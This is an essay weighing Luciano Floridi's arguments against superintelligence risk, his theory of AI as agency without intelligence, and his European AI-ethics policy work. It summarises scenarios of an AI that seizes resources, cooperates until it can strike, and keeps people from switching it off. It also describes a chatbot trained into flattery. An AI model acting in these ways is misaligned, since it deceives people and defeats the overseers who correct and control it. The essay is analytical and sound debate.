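# Luciano Floridi on superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2026

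## What did Floridi argue against the fear of superintelligence?

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher of information who was a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute for many years and is now founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center. Since 2015 he has argued that people have no good reason to fear superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans at all intellectual work.

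The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and called it "ultraintelligent". He reasoned that since designing machines is also intellectual work, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion"; many now call it the singularity. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how such a machine might arise and why it might destroy humanity. Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", and early in 2015 Bill Gates said that he was worried too.

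Floridi also published a book in 2014, *The Fourth Revolution*, on how information technology changes people's idea of themselves. The American philosopher John Searle reviewed it together with Bostrom's book and rejected both. Floridi replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle had misread him. He said that he had written about ordinary artefacts "no cleverer than a toaster", and that machines cannot think.

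He then made his case in four texts that share many sentences. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015) appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. The Financial Times published his column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* in January 2016, and the online magazine Aeon published his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* that May. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022) is a longer version of the Aeon essay.

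### Three dogmas

Floridi calls people who fear superintelligence Singularitarians and describes them as a church with three dogmas: some form of superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future; humanity runs a major risk of being ruled by it; and people now alive have a primary duty to ensure that it either never comes or is benign. He sees these beliefs as an apocalyptic story of good against evil, and he remarks that believers like to predict dates near enough to cause worry but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.

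*Future of AI 5*, a blog post published on 9 May 2016, the same day as the Aeon essay, also likened the singularity to a religion. An update to the post acknowledges that Floridi had made the comparison first.

The creed describes Bostrom only loosely. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close comparative reading of the two philosophers, points to an afterword in which Bostrom denied that he was predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Floridi may have noticed the poor fit, because in 2022 he rewrote the first dogma to cover anyone who thinks superintelligence "likely or at least not impossible". The new wording covers more of his opponents, but it also covers Floridi himself, since he holds that "true AI" (his name for a machine with real, general intelligence, as in films) is logically possible.

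### Granting the "if"

Floridi agreed that a superintelligence would be dangerous, though his tone might suggest otherwise. If one appeared, he wrote in 2015, "then we would be in deep trouble". In 2022 he went further and corrected Hawking's "could" to "would". But he objected that this conditional doesn't show whether a superintelligence will appear, and compared it to saying that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

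The logic is fine, and Floridi concedes a lot, because much of Bostrom's book defends exactly this conditional. In Simeone's summary, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could easily have goals unlike any human's, would probably have reasons to seize resources whatever its goals, and might cooperate only until it was strong enough to strike. Floridi disputes none of these steps, so the disagreement is almost entirely about probability. In a single footnote in 2022, he mentions Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and recommends a book review to readers who want to know the limits of their books.

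Floridi argues that superintelligence is only a logical possibility, not a real danger, and supports this by separating two uses of "could". Someone who already feels unwell and says "I could be sick tomorrow" is describing a real prospect. Someone who says he could be a butterfly dreaming of being human means only that the idea contains no contradiction. A possibility of the second kind doesn't justify acting, just as you wouldn't start spending because an unknown relative could have died and left you $10 million. The 2022 version adds Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that it exists, but that is no reason to take it seriously. Floridi calls the singularity "just a case of teapotism". He contrasts believers in superintelligence with a resident of Japan who warns of a possible earthquake,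 which is a real danger.

The distinction is sound, but it does not put superintelligence in the same class as a teapot orbiting the sun. Nobody is trying to put a teapot there, and no known process would leave one there. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, and in 2016 well-funded laboratories were trying to produce it by other means. *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, another 2016 essay in Aeon, reported that most AI specialists thought machine intelligence more likely than not within the century. Specialists may be wrong, and Floridi makes fun of their record, citing Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years and the prediction by Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of Ethernet, that the internet would collapse in 1996. But a poor forecasting record is a reason to be less sure of any forecast, including the forecast that nothing will happen.

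Another reply is that a small chance of a vast harm still matters. People usually make this case by multiplying the harm by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a probability of one in a thousand gives an expected toll of eight million deaths, which would justify a good deal of research and regulation, but the expected toll falls to eight deaths if the probability is one in a billion.

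Floridi's answer to "better safe than sorry" is that by the same logic you should always carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. Read generously, this is a fair warning about multiplying probability by harm. If every story without a contradiction earned some probability, a big enough imagined harm could justify any precaution. But the argument works only for someone who already thinks superintelligence is about as implausible as vampires. Floridi gives no figure, and "utterly implausible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. In an interview for The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse*, he compared asking when machines might take over to asking when an alien might land on Earth. Simeone quotes Bostrom's view that declining to give probabilities "would not make the epistemic problem go away", which seems right. Floridi does not say in these texts how much caution he would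 think reasonable at a probability of, say, 1%.

### Parking software, trees and turkeys

Floridi says that when Singularitarians run out of hypotheticals, they turn to existing technology. They begin with real troubles, such as job losses and drones gone awry, then jump to a car with a mind of its own. He says it "remains unclear" how a superintelligence would develop from the ability to park in a tight spot. In the Financial Times, he compared this to climbing a tree, which is not the start of a trip to the moon because the treetop is "the end of the journey". He later said he believed the image came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Floridi also predicts that his robot vacuum cleaner will clean better every year but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

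This is a good objection to anyone who reasons from a list of successes. Chess supports it, because people once supposed that a machine would need a high degree of general intelligence to play like a grandmaster, and engineers then got there with a special-purpose program that could do nothing else. In Simeone's account, Bostrom uses the same example to show how badly people judge which tasks need intelligence. But an observer can't tell from the image which achievements are trees. That depends on whether the methods behind a narrow skill carry over to other skills, which can differ from one method to the next, so a parking program is weak evidence either way.

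Floridi says that Singularitarians turn to mathematics as a last resort, and above all to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He objects that transistors measure computing power, not intelligence, and that growth which starts out exponential may not stay exponential. He illustrates the second point with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 in 2014, so if the trend persists, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows, then flattens.

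A standard formula for such a curve is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the moment of fastest growth. Long before m, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a plain exponential, whatever the value of L. So Floridi is right that early growth does not prove growth without end. For the same reason, early growth does not show where the ceiling is, and a superintelligence does not need endless growth. It needs a ceiling some way above human ability. Turkeys have well-understood limits in bone and muscle; Floridi names a limit for transistors, which melt if they get too small, but none for intelligence in machines.

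In 2022 Floridi made a shorter argument, that present and foreseeable machines have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and adding zeros to zero still gives zero. If the premise holds, no growth curve matters. But his opponents deny the premise, and Good's definition makes it less relevant than it looks. Good defined his machine by its performance, as one that surpasses people in "all the intellectual activities of any man". Good's loop needs a machine that designs machines better than engineers do, whether or not it understands what it is doing. Floridi himself says that machines succeed at more and more tasks without intelligence.

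### Does ignorance of how to build it count against it?

Floridi's main argument in the 2015 essay, the Aeon essay and the 2022 version, though not in the Financial Times column, is that "we have no idea how" to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. He and John Searle discussed AI at a conference in Oslo on 20–21 October 2016, which Floridi announced in *A discussion about AI between John Searle and Luciano Floridi*. According to Ny Tid's *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit*, they agreed that a thinking, conscious machine is possible in theory, but that people must first learn how the brain produces consciousness.

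We may not need to understand intelligence before we can build it, since evolution produced brains without understanding anything. Floridi's own example from 2022 is also awkward for his argument. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learnt to play Go better than any human from the rules alone, by playing against itself, which he compares to a pair of knives sharpening each other. Its engineers did not have to work out how a Go master thinks, because they wrote a procedure that found good play on its own. Go is a closed game with a clear winner, so this success does not show that the same method works for intelligence in general. It does show that we can sometimes build a machine that does something we do not understand.

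Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related point against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* holds that no one can model the human nervous system well enough. He replies that they have shown at most that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that other kinds of theory may be developed. Floridi's appeal to "current and foreseeable understanding" has the same gap, because discoveries can't be foreseen.

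Stuart Russell's favourite example is nuclear energy. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract usable energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Floridi has answered a similar argument. When a colleague told him that the singularity deserved to be taken seriously because flying had seemed impossible too, he replied that one could put anything in the place of the singularity, "being immortal" for instance. Floridi was right that this argument is hopeless as a proof, but Rutherford's mistake does show that an expert's "nobody knows how" can go out of date within a day. Not knowing how to build something is decent evidence that it will not arrive next year, but poor evidence about the next fifty years.

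Floridi's second, more technical argument comes from the theory of computation. Every computer is a version of the Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of what a computer can do, and the model has proven limits. For some problems, called undecidable, no algorithm can always give a correct yes or no answer. In the Aeon essay Floridi concluded that "no conscious, intelligent entity is going to emerge from a Turing Machine". The limits do not establish this, because nobody has shown that humans can solve undecidable problems either, and a machine could far outdo every human without solving one. By 2022 he had changed the sentence to say that nobody "seems able to explain how" such an entity might emerge.

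### Why he also rejects the disbelievers

Floridi places himself in what he calls "the boring middle", between the Singularitarians and the AItheists. The AItheists argue that AI is just computers, computers are Turing machines, Turing machines only manipulate symbols, and nothing that only manipulates symbols can think, know or be conscious. Floridi says he sympathises with this argument and accepts much of it. But he rejects the step from "there is no true AI" to "AI causes no problems, so relax and enjoy the gadgets", because machines that understand nothing can still change politics, work and people's sense of who they are. He also complains that the list of things computers will never do keeps changing.

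Searle is his chief example, but an imperfect one. In the review that started the quarrel, which Hibbard (2014) quotes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Floridi agrees that they would lack intelligence but not that they would lack agency. But when Searle spoke in Oslo, he did not think a conscious machine was impossible in principle. Most of his printed rejoinder instead concerned Floridi's claim that "what is real is informational". Searle objected that information depends on conscious minds.

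Someone can hold the AItheist premises and still be more alarmed than Floridi. Floridi cites a volume on Searle that J. Mark Bishop co-edited for the view that computers cannot process meaning. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop thinks Hawking is wrong about the singularity but "essentially correct" to see an existential danger in the wide deployment of autonomous machines.

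Floridi's middle position also has a weakness. Against both churches, he cites Turing, who called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A few lines later, Floridi says that our machines are not conscious or intelligent. If the question is meaningless, so are that answer and his forecast that true AI is implausible.

### Two replies

The Next Web published a furious response, *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), a week after the Financial Times column. Much of it is abuse ("Mickey Mouse philosophers"), but it makes a few real points. Floridi had written that there had been "no progress" towards passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation, and had cited a silly answer from the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on that test. The Next Web replied that the answer came from the 2014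 contest and that the program had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. One silly answer was thin evidence for calling a whole class of fears "scientifically unjustified". The reply is weaker on the larger question. It argues that something may still happen even if it has not happened yet, which is true, but Floridi had never denied this. Its appeal to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" is open to the objection he made with his turkey example.

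Simeone gives a calmer and more useful reading of the dispute, as one about which futures are worth imagining. In her account, Bostrom thinks a danger is worth thinking through if it is logically possible, while Floridi requires it to be plausible, which stops people from imagining it at all. She also suggests that Floridi draws attention to slow, undramatic harms that people overlook when they focus on dramatic stories.

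Her contrast oversimplifies Bostrom's position a little. She reports that he also appeals to the state of the field: money and reputation were flowing into AI, and he thought another collapse as deep as the earlier ones unlikely. That is an argument for plausibility, though not necessarily a convincing one. She also notes that Bostrom dislikes the film monsters as much as Floridi does and complained about "those inane Terminator pictures". Floridi refers often to Terminator, Skynet and Godzilla in his essays. He argues against fears drawn from films and mostly doesn't address Bostrom's more careful case.

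### From "laughable" to "not now, not never"

Floridi's arguments barely changed between 2015 and 2022, but his verdicts did. In 2015 he called any concern about superintelligence "laughable". In the Financial Times he called such anxieties "scientifically unjustified", and in Aeon he wrote that "we should not lose sleep" over them. The 2022 text keeps the line about sleep and adds a passage before it, in which he writes that people confuse "will never happen" with "is impossible". He argues that true AI is possible only in the way that a calculation longer than the life of the universe is possible. He is disappointed in experts who "timidly hide behind" a "not yet" or a "not for a long time". To the best of our knowledge, he says, the real answer is "not now, not never", by which he means that true AI is not going to happen.

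The phrase is not in the 2015 essay or the Financial Times column. In the Aeon essay, the sentence calling true AI "utterly implausible" comes immediately before the one about having no idea how to engineer it. *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017), a blogger's commentary with long quotations, shows the same order. In 2022, the new passage appears between those two sentences.

Floridi's old argument, "We have no idea how to begin", is a fairly good reason to think true AI is not possible yet, but hardly a reason to think it never will be. Anyone can estimate how long a calculation will take and compare that with the age of the universe, but no such estimate exists for true AI. Being wrong about "never" would also be more serious on Floridi's own view, because he goes further than most of the people he criticises and says that if Terminator were merely not possible for a long time, "we should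 panic. Immediately."

Floridi argues that the singularity deserves no more attention than the teapot unless someone shows that something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" makes the emergence of superintelligence "even remotely plausible". Remote plausibility would be enough, so his position is open to evidence in a way he says the Singularitarians' is not. But the condition is vague, because he does not say what kind of result would qualify or who would judge it. Better performance at tasks would not be enough for him, because he treats that as different from thinking. The one test he proposed with a date, a bet on the Turing test, would not settle the matter either, because in 2022 he called passing it a necessary but insufficient condition for a form of intelligence.

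## Did large language models change his view of the risk?

Large language models changed Floridi's account of what AI is, but not his view that superintelligence is science fiction. Between 2020 and 2026 he developed a theory he calls agency without intelligence, according to which AI completes tasks successfully, and learns to do them better, without understanding anything. With this theory he can accept almost any success by a machine and still deny that a thinking machine is on its way, but it is less clear that the theory gives anyone a reason to feel safe.

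### GPT-3 and the mown lawn

OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti examined it that year in *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*. The paper opens with an example in which either Alice or a robot mower called Ambrogio has cut a lawn, and nobody can tell which by looking at the grass.

They borrowed the terms "reversible" and "irreversible" from computing. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so it is reversible because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is irreversible because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. They call a question irreversible if the answer doesn't show whether a person or a machine produced it. Simple questions of fact are usually irreversible. Asking how many feet fit in a shoe is more likely to be reversible,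 because a good answer takes some grasp of feet and shoes, and a bad one shows that it came from a machine.

Floridi and Chiriatti then tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. It solved x + 4 = 10 but failed to solve x + 40000 = 100000. Anyone who understands subtraction finds the two problems equally easy, so the failure suggested that GPT-3 was continuing familiar patterns of text. Their test of meaning was the Turing test, which they thought GPT-3 would fail when asked questions about meaning and context. In the ethical test, they asked what it thought about black people, and it repeated racist stereotypes from the human writing in its training data.

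They concluded that OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to pass any of these tests, and that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "uninformed science fiction". The tests are decent evidence about GPT-3 but poor evidence about whether it was the beginning of general AI, since later versions of a system can do well at things an early version fails.

### Form without meaning

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later, in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial for the journal Philosophy & Technology, Floridi (2023) called the abilities of language models "extraordinary, as even the most sceptical must admit". He also wrote that the models "do not think, reason or understand" and are "not a step towards any sci-fi AI".

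His argument starts from the claim that the models work statistically on the form of text, while people work on its meaning, and that the two methods can give the same result. In an interview with three Brazilian researchers, published as *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2024), he compared this to doing a jigsaw. A person doing a 5,000-piece puzzle of Copacabana looks at the picture and groups the blue pieces, while a machine does the puzzle face down and goes by the shape of each piece. Someone who sees the finished puzzle assumes that the machine understood the picture, because a person would have done it that way.

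The jigsaw illustrates Floridi's point clearly but leaves out a difficulty. The cut of a jigsaw has nothing to do with the picture, whereas the order of words in a text depends heavily on what the text is about. A program that has to predict the next line of a chess commentary will do better if it keeps track of where the pieces are. So to handle form very well, a program may need to represent some of what the text is about. Floridi could answer that this still isn't understanding, and he may be right, but then we can infer little from a machine's lack of understanding about what it will be able to do.

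In the editorial he showed the gap between form and meaning by asking ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The question contains its own answer, because the only daughter of Laura's mother must be Laura. Floridi called the reply "kindly idiotic". He also admitted that he should perhaps write "was" instead of "is", because the models keep learning, and he compared most of their errors to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that developers haven't yet fixed. This concession is significant because if developers can fix each failure once somebody reports it, a list of failures describes only one version of a model and can't support a claim about all models.

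In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they repeat text by chance and pattern without understanding it. Floridi only partly agreed. He wrote that real parrots are more intelligent than any AI, and that language models restructure what they have read into new text rather than just repeating or juxtaposing it. He preferred to compare them to a search engine's autocomplete, or to lazy students who combine bits of a dozen references into a coherent essay they barely understand.

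Floridi's last step is to argue that ChatGPT has a new kind of agency. He says it did far better than GPT-3 because OpenAI had added reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour according to a score. For ChatGPT, people compared possible replies, and training made the replies they preferred more likely. Unlike a sea wave, which also changes things, ChatGPT can learn to change them differently or better, "without having to be intelligent to do so". He calls this *agere sine intelligere*, Latin for acting without understanding.

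### What counts as an agent

Floridi had already described agents without minds in 2004, when he and Jeff Sanders set out three criteria for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct outside trigger; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state. A basic thermostat is interactive but not adaptable, because it can't change its rules.

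Floridi gave Vilaça and Karasinski nearly the same list of three features twenty years later. Rivers and volcanoes don't qualify because they don't learn from what they do. Human agency has all three features and understanding as well. AI falls between the two, and he says nothing in history had done so before, because until recently even a cat needed some intelligence to catch a mouse.

Whether a chatbot counts as adaptable depends on whether you include its training. It clearly adapts during training, but developers usually fix a model's internal settings before they release it, and with those settings fixed it doesn't rewrite its own rules in any lasting way. Floridi and Sanders allowed for this, since they held that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

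He still has to explain how a machine with no intelligence can succeed at tasks such as washing dishes or parking a car, which go disastrously when a person does them without thinking. His answer is enveloping, or adapting the world to the machine. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers put a simple mechanism in a closed box, with racks for the plates and a fixed programme, rather than building a robot to wash plates at a sink as people do. Inside that box, the mechanism needs no understanding. Driverless cars similarly depend on satellites and white lines on the road, and he thinks one would get nowhere on an open path in a remote part of Brazil.

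Enveloping also carries a risk, which he illustrated with Rio de Janeiro. If the city were rebuilt around driverless buses, people walking dogs and children playing might be in the way. People would become like foreigners in a world designed for algorithms.

This account works well for dishwashers, and it explains why a machine can be brilliant in one place and useless a metre away. It is less reassuring about language models. People had already put much of their work, money and correspondence into text and software, mostly for their own convenience, so a model that can read text and operate software already has a very large envelope. If success depends on the envelope, machines can keep gaining power as it grows without becoming more intelligent in Floridi's sense.

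### The theory becomes a book

By the time he published his book on the ethics of AI, Floridi had come to describe AI in general as agency without intelligence. *Ética de la inteligencia artificial de Luciano Floridi*, López's review of the Spanish edition, quotes the book's central thesis that AI is an unprecedented divorce between agency and intelligence.

Floridi extended the account in a 2025 paper on the "multiple realisability of agency". Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if very different things can have it, as a sundial and a quartz watch can both tell the time. In his view, animals, people, organisations and software can all be agents in different ways, so a new kind of agent is not necessarily a new kind of mind.

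His book *La differenza fondamentale* followed in November 2025. In the preface to the Spanish translation, *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will soon say "AI" as they now say "horsepower", without looking for hooves in the engine. He insists that he is not playing the technology down. He thinks that agency without intelligence is as revolutionary as new intelligent beings would be, and that only human ingenuity limits how far it can go.

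In the book, Floridi also attributes belief in superintelligence to two habits that encourage each other. People talk about machines as if they were minds, and scientists describe minds as if they were computers. He adds that investors' excitement and science-fiction stories about ultraintelligence also reinforce each other. He says the book does not speculate about hypothetical scenarios, which he leaves to futurologists, "our new astrologers".

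He also conjectures that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is inherently fallible. He bases this on a trade-off between certainty and scope: a program that follows strict logical rules can guarantee correct results only in a narrow field, and a model that can take on almost any task has to give up that guarantee. If the conjecture is right, it is a good reason not to rely blindly on such models. But it doesn't bear much on whether they could become dangerous, since people also make mistakes and are still capable of a great deal.

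### When interviewers asked him directly

Kleber Candiotto, one of the Brazilian interviewers, asked whether generative AI had changed Floridi's criticism of the Singularitarians. Floridi replied that the problem, by which he meant belief in the singularity, had "become worse". He said that ChatGPT had done things some people thought impossible, so they reasoned "today this, tomorrow something else" and concluded that the singularity was coming. He told Vilaça and Karasinski that no such AI was coming "at any time in the future". Candiotto also asked about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. Floridi said that Searle's argument still held.

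He did add two arguments, one of which concerns motives. Earlier Singularitarians were sincere believers, he said, but the people now spreading the idea make money from it or run large laboratories. He accused Elon Musk of hypocrisy for signing a letter that called for a halt to AI and then buying the equipment for an AI company within days. A commercial interest is a fair reason to distrust someone's forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false, and the argument doesn't apply to people who have no such interest.

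The other is a reply to the argument that since evolution produced brains, people should be able to produce intelligence too. Floridi said that nature also made the solar system, and nobody concludes that engineers could build one. He is right that nature having made something doesn't prove that people can. But the solar system is a bad comparison, because its size is what stops us from building one. A brain weighs about a kilogram and a half and uses less power than an old light bulb, so if something prevents people from building an equivalent, it must be something other than size, and he doesn't say what.

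He took the same position in interviews in 2026. Fontevecchia's *Luciano Floridi* (2026), a September interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, presented him as holding that AI is agency and that people should not try to halt it. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview that month with ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, he said that enthusiasts and prophets of doom "work as allies", because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing people. He had argued this in an Italian newspaper column in February 2020 and said he had "not changed" his mind.

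He also told ISSNAF that AI systems now "do advanced maths", along with translation, diagnosis and sonnets, "without understanding anything whatsoever". In 2020 he used GPT-3's trouble with a simple equation as part of his evidence that it understood nothing. Six years later he doesn't count success at much harder mathematics as evidence of understanding. Floridi could consistently argue that failure can reveal a lack of understanding even though success can't prove that a machine understands. He told the Brazilians that if you find clean plates at his house, you can't tell whether he or the dishwasher washed them. But this makes his thesis much harder to test, because as machines answer more of the reversible questions of 2020 well, fewer are left that could show whether he is right.

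In November 2026, Floridi said people ought to have a "good fear" of AI because it is an extremely powerful tool, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026). This fear does not extend to an apocalypse. On 3 December, Garcia (2026) republished an El País interview in Portuguese as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*. In its headline, Floridi calls the theory of an AI apocalypse the sum of misinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. He again called the change AI brings astonishing and again objected to the word "intelligence".

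### Critics who doubt the agency

Some philosophers have questioned the other half of the thesis. Van Lier (2023) doubts AI's agency rather than its intelligence. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue in detail against the agency of language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024), drawing on theories that tie the mind to a living body. On their view, an autonomous agent has to produce and maintain itself by its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with the world. They find that a language model such as ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks", fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third.

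Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "agent". Barandiaran and Almendros require something close to a living thing, while Floridi requires only interaction, autonomy and learning. Their finding that language models have no goals of their own supports his view of the risk. But it also shows that the definition settles little, because a system that can run a company's accounts or break into its computers can do the same damage under either one.

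### Does a dangerous machine need to understand?

Floridi's reassurance that AI will not threaten humanity depends on his claim that it understands nothing. But the usual arguments for AI risk, including Bostrom's, are about what a system would do, not what it would understand. They need only a system that pursues goals effectively in many situations and whose goals differ from what people want. Floridi himself says that his phone plays chess far better than he does, with the understanding of "my grandmother's coffee pot". If that is enough for chess, it isn't obvious why it couldn't be enough for other tasks.

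He told the Brazilians a story meant to show how limited AI is. When a fire alarm goes off, a human chess player leaves the building, but the program keeps playing until the fire destroys it. People who fear AI could use the same story as a warning, because they worry about systems that ignore everything except their goal. The chess program is harmless because it can only move chess pieces, and that limit would not apply to a system that pursued its goal in the same way but could move money or write software.

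Floridi and Sanders had argued in 2004, well before large language models, that an artificial agent could be a source of moral evil without having mental states. They held that such an agent could be accountable for the harm, because people could identify it as the source and modify or disconnect it, but not responsible as a person is.

His main reply is that machines have no purposes of their own, and that people decide whether an output is worth producing, and why. This is a good answer to films in which robots come to resent their owners, but a weaker one to the possibility that training gives a system an aim nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, developers supply a score and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. If the people who rate a chatbot's replies tend to prefer flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter, although nobody asked for that. Floridi cannot easily dismiss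 this, because he says reinforcement learning made ChatGPT a new kind of agent.

He also argues that responsibility stays with the people who design, buy and deploy a system. "The task can be delegated. The responsibility cannot," he told ISSNAF. This seems right as a view about blame, and it is useful because companies that expect to answer for damage have a reason to prevent it. But people can be responsible for a system they are unable to control. In his book Floridi grants that the "decider" may be an AI system operating autonomously and influenced by developers, users and other AI systems, and that traditional models of responsibility may not be enough. A large enough catastrophe might also leave nobody to hold anyone responsible.

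## Which AI risks did he put first in his policy work?

In his policy work, Floridi prioritized the harms that people cause by using AI badly, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and damage that nobody is held responsible for. He also worried that fear would lead people to use AI too little. He did not include superintelligence among these risks. European institutions shared much of this agenda, but they never dropped the long-term risks entirely, and EU rules now cover the possibility that people lose control of an AI model.

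### "Irresponsibly distracting"

In his 2015 essay, Floridi wrote that he used to find belief in superintelligence merely funny, like wearing a tinfoil hat, but now considered it "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget about environmental disasters, financial crises, terrorism, famine and poverty. In 2022, he called it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. Elon Musk had guessed that AI was our biggest existential threat, and Floridi replied that the biggest threat was climate change.

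Most of these evils have little to do with AI, so Floridi's argument also counts against his own work. If unsafe water makes it immoral to spend time on superintelligence, it should also be immoral to spend time on biased credit scores, or on the "right to be forgotten" online, on which he advised Google. He could answer that biased credit scores exist and superintelligence never will. But then the charge of distraction depends entirely on his argument that superintelligence is implausible, and anyone who rejects that argument has no reason to accept the charge. Researchers can test one separate claim in the charge, that worrying about superintelligence leaves people with less attention for other problems.

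Floridi ended the 2022 essay with five challenges that he thought deserved attention instead. AI should be good for the environment, treat people as ends, never merely as means, share the benefits of automation widely, predict people's behaviour without undermining their freedom, and "make us more human". The abstract of Floridi (2024), *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his introduction to a special issue of a philosophy journal, lists the more familiar issues of accountability, transparency, bias and privacy.

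### AI4People and the risk of too little AI

Floridi had already put this ordering into a policy document in 2018, when he chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a project of the European institute Atomium-EISMD. The project's main report, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), describes four opportunities and pairs each with a risk. AI can help people fulfil themselves, but it can also devalue their skills, and it can let them do more while leaving nobody responsible. It can help societies achieve more, but it can also weaken human control, and it can help people cooperate while nudging them into choices they didn't make.

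The report classifies AI's benefits and risks by how much people use AI and for what. Good use brings the benefits. Overuse is mostly careless, as when a hospital relies on automated diagnosis until its doctors lose the skill and cannot cope when the system fails. Misuse is deliberate and ranges from email scams to cyber-warfare. Underuse means missing benefits because of fear, ignorance, "misplaced concerns" or clumsy regulation, and the report compares it to the public backlash against genetically modified crops.

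It is sensible to include underuse, since a hospital that refuses a good diagnostic tool also harms patients. But the scheme offers no way to tell misplaced concerns from justified ones, which is what people disagree about. It also sorts risks by what people do with AI, so a system that pursued an aim nobody had chosen would have to count as overuse. The committee did leave some room for this kind of risk when it discussed preventing harm, because it included harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines" as well as harm that people intend.

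For its ethical principles, the committee compared six existing sets, with 47 principles between them, and found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of the ground:

- beneficence, or doing good;
- non-maleficence, or doing no harm;
- autonomy, or people's power to decide for themselves;
- justice, including a fair sharing of benefits.

It added explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and that somebody is accountable for how it works. Under the principle of autonomy, people may delegate decisions to a machine but should always be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

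One of the six sets was the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference linked to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks. Floridi and colleagues noted the principles' warning about "recursive self-improvement", which is essentially Good's machine that designs better machines, and their call for caution about the upper limits of future AI. They concluded that their own five principles captured the meaning of all 47. So although Floridi compares this danger to a vampire in his essays, the report, with him as first author, treats it without jokes as one that "do no harm" should cover.

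The danger doesn't reappear in the 20 recommendations, which deal with courts, compensation, audits for bias, insurance, research funding and education, though some of them would still help against it. The committee wanted Europe to decide which tasks nobody should delegate to AI. It also proposed an EU agency, modelled on the European Medicines Agency, to evaluate AI products scientifically and monitor them after release, as is done for drugs. Someone worried about superintelligence could support all of these proposals. They would add that the autopilot rule only works if the machine doesn't prevent people from switching it off, and that engineers may have to work hard to ensure this.

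### What the Expert Group argued about

AI4People gave Floridi considerable influence. According to the 2025 paper *An absurdist ethics of AI*, his work practically defined the debate on AI ethics, especially in Europe. He also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society.

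The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, with the same five principles as AI4People. The European Commission had received more than 500 comments when the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. The final version followed that April and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Do good" was gone. As Digital Watch reported in *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*, the group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

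- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

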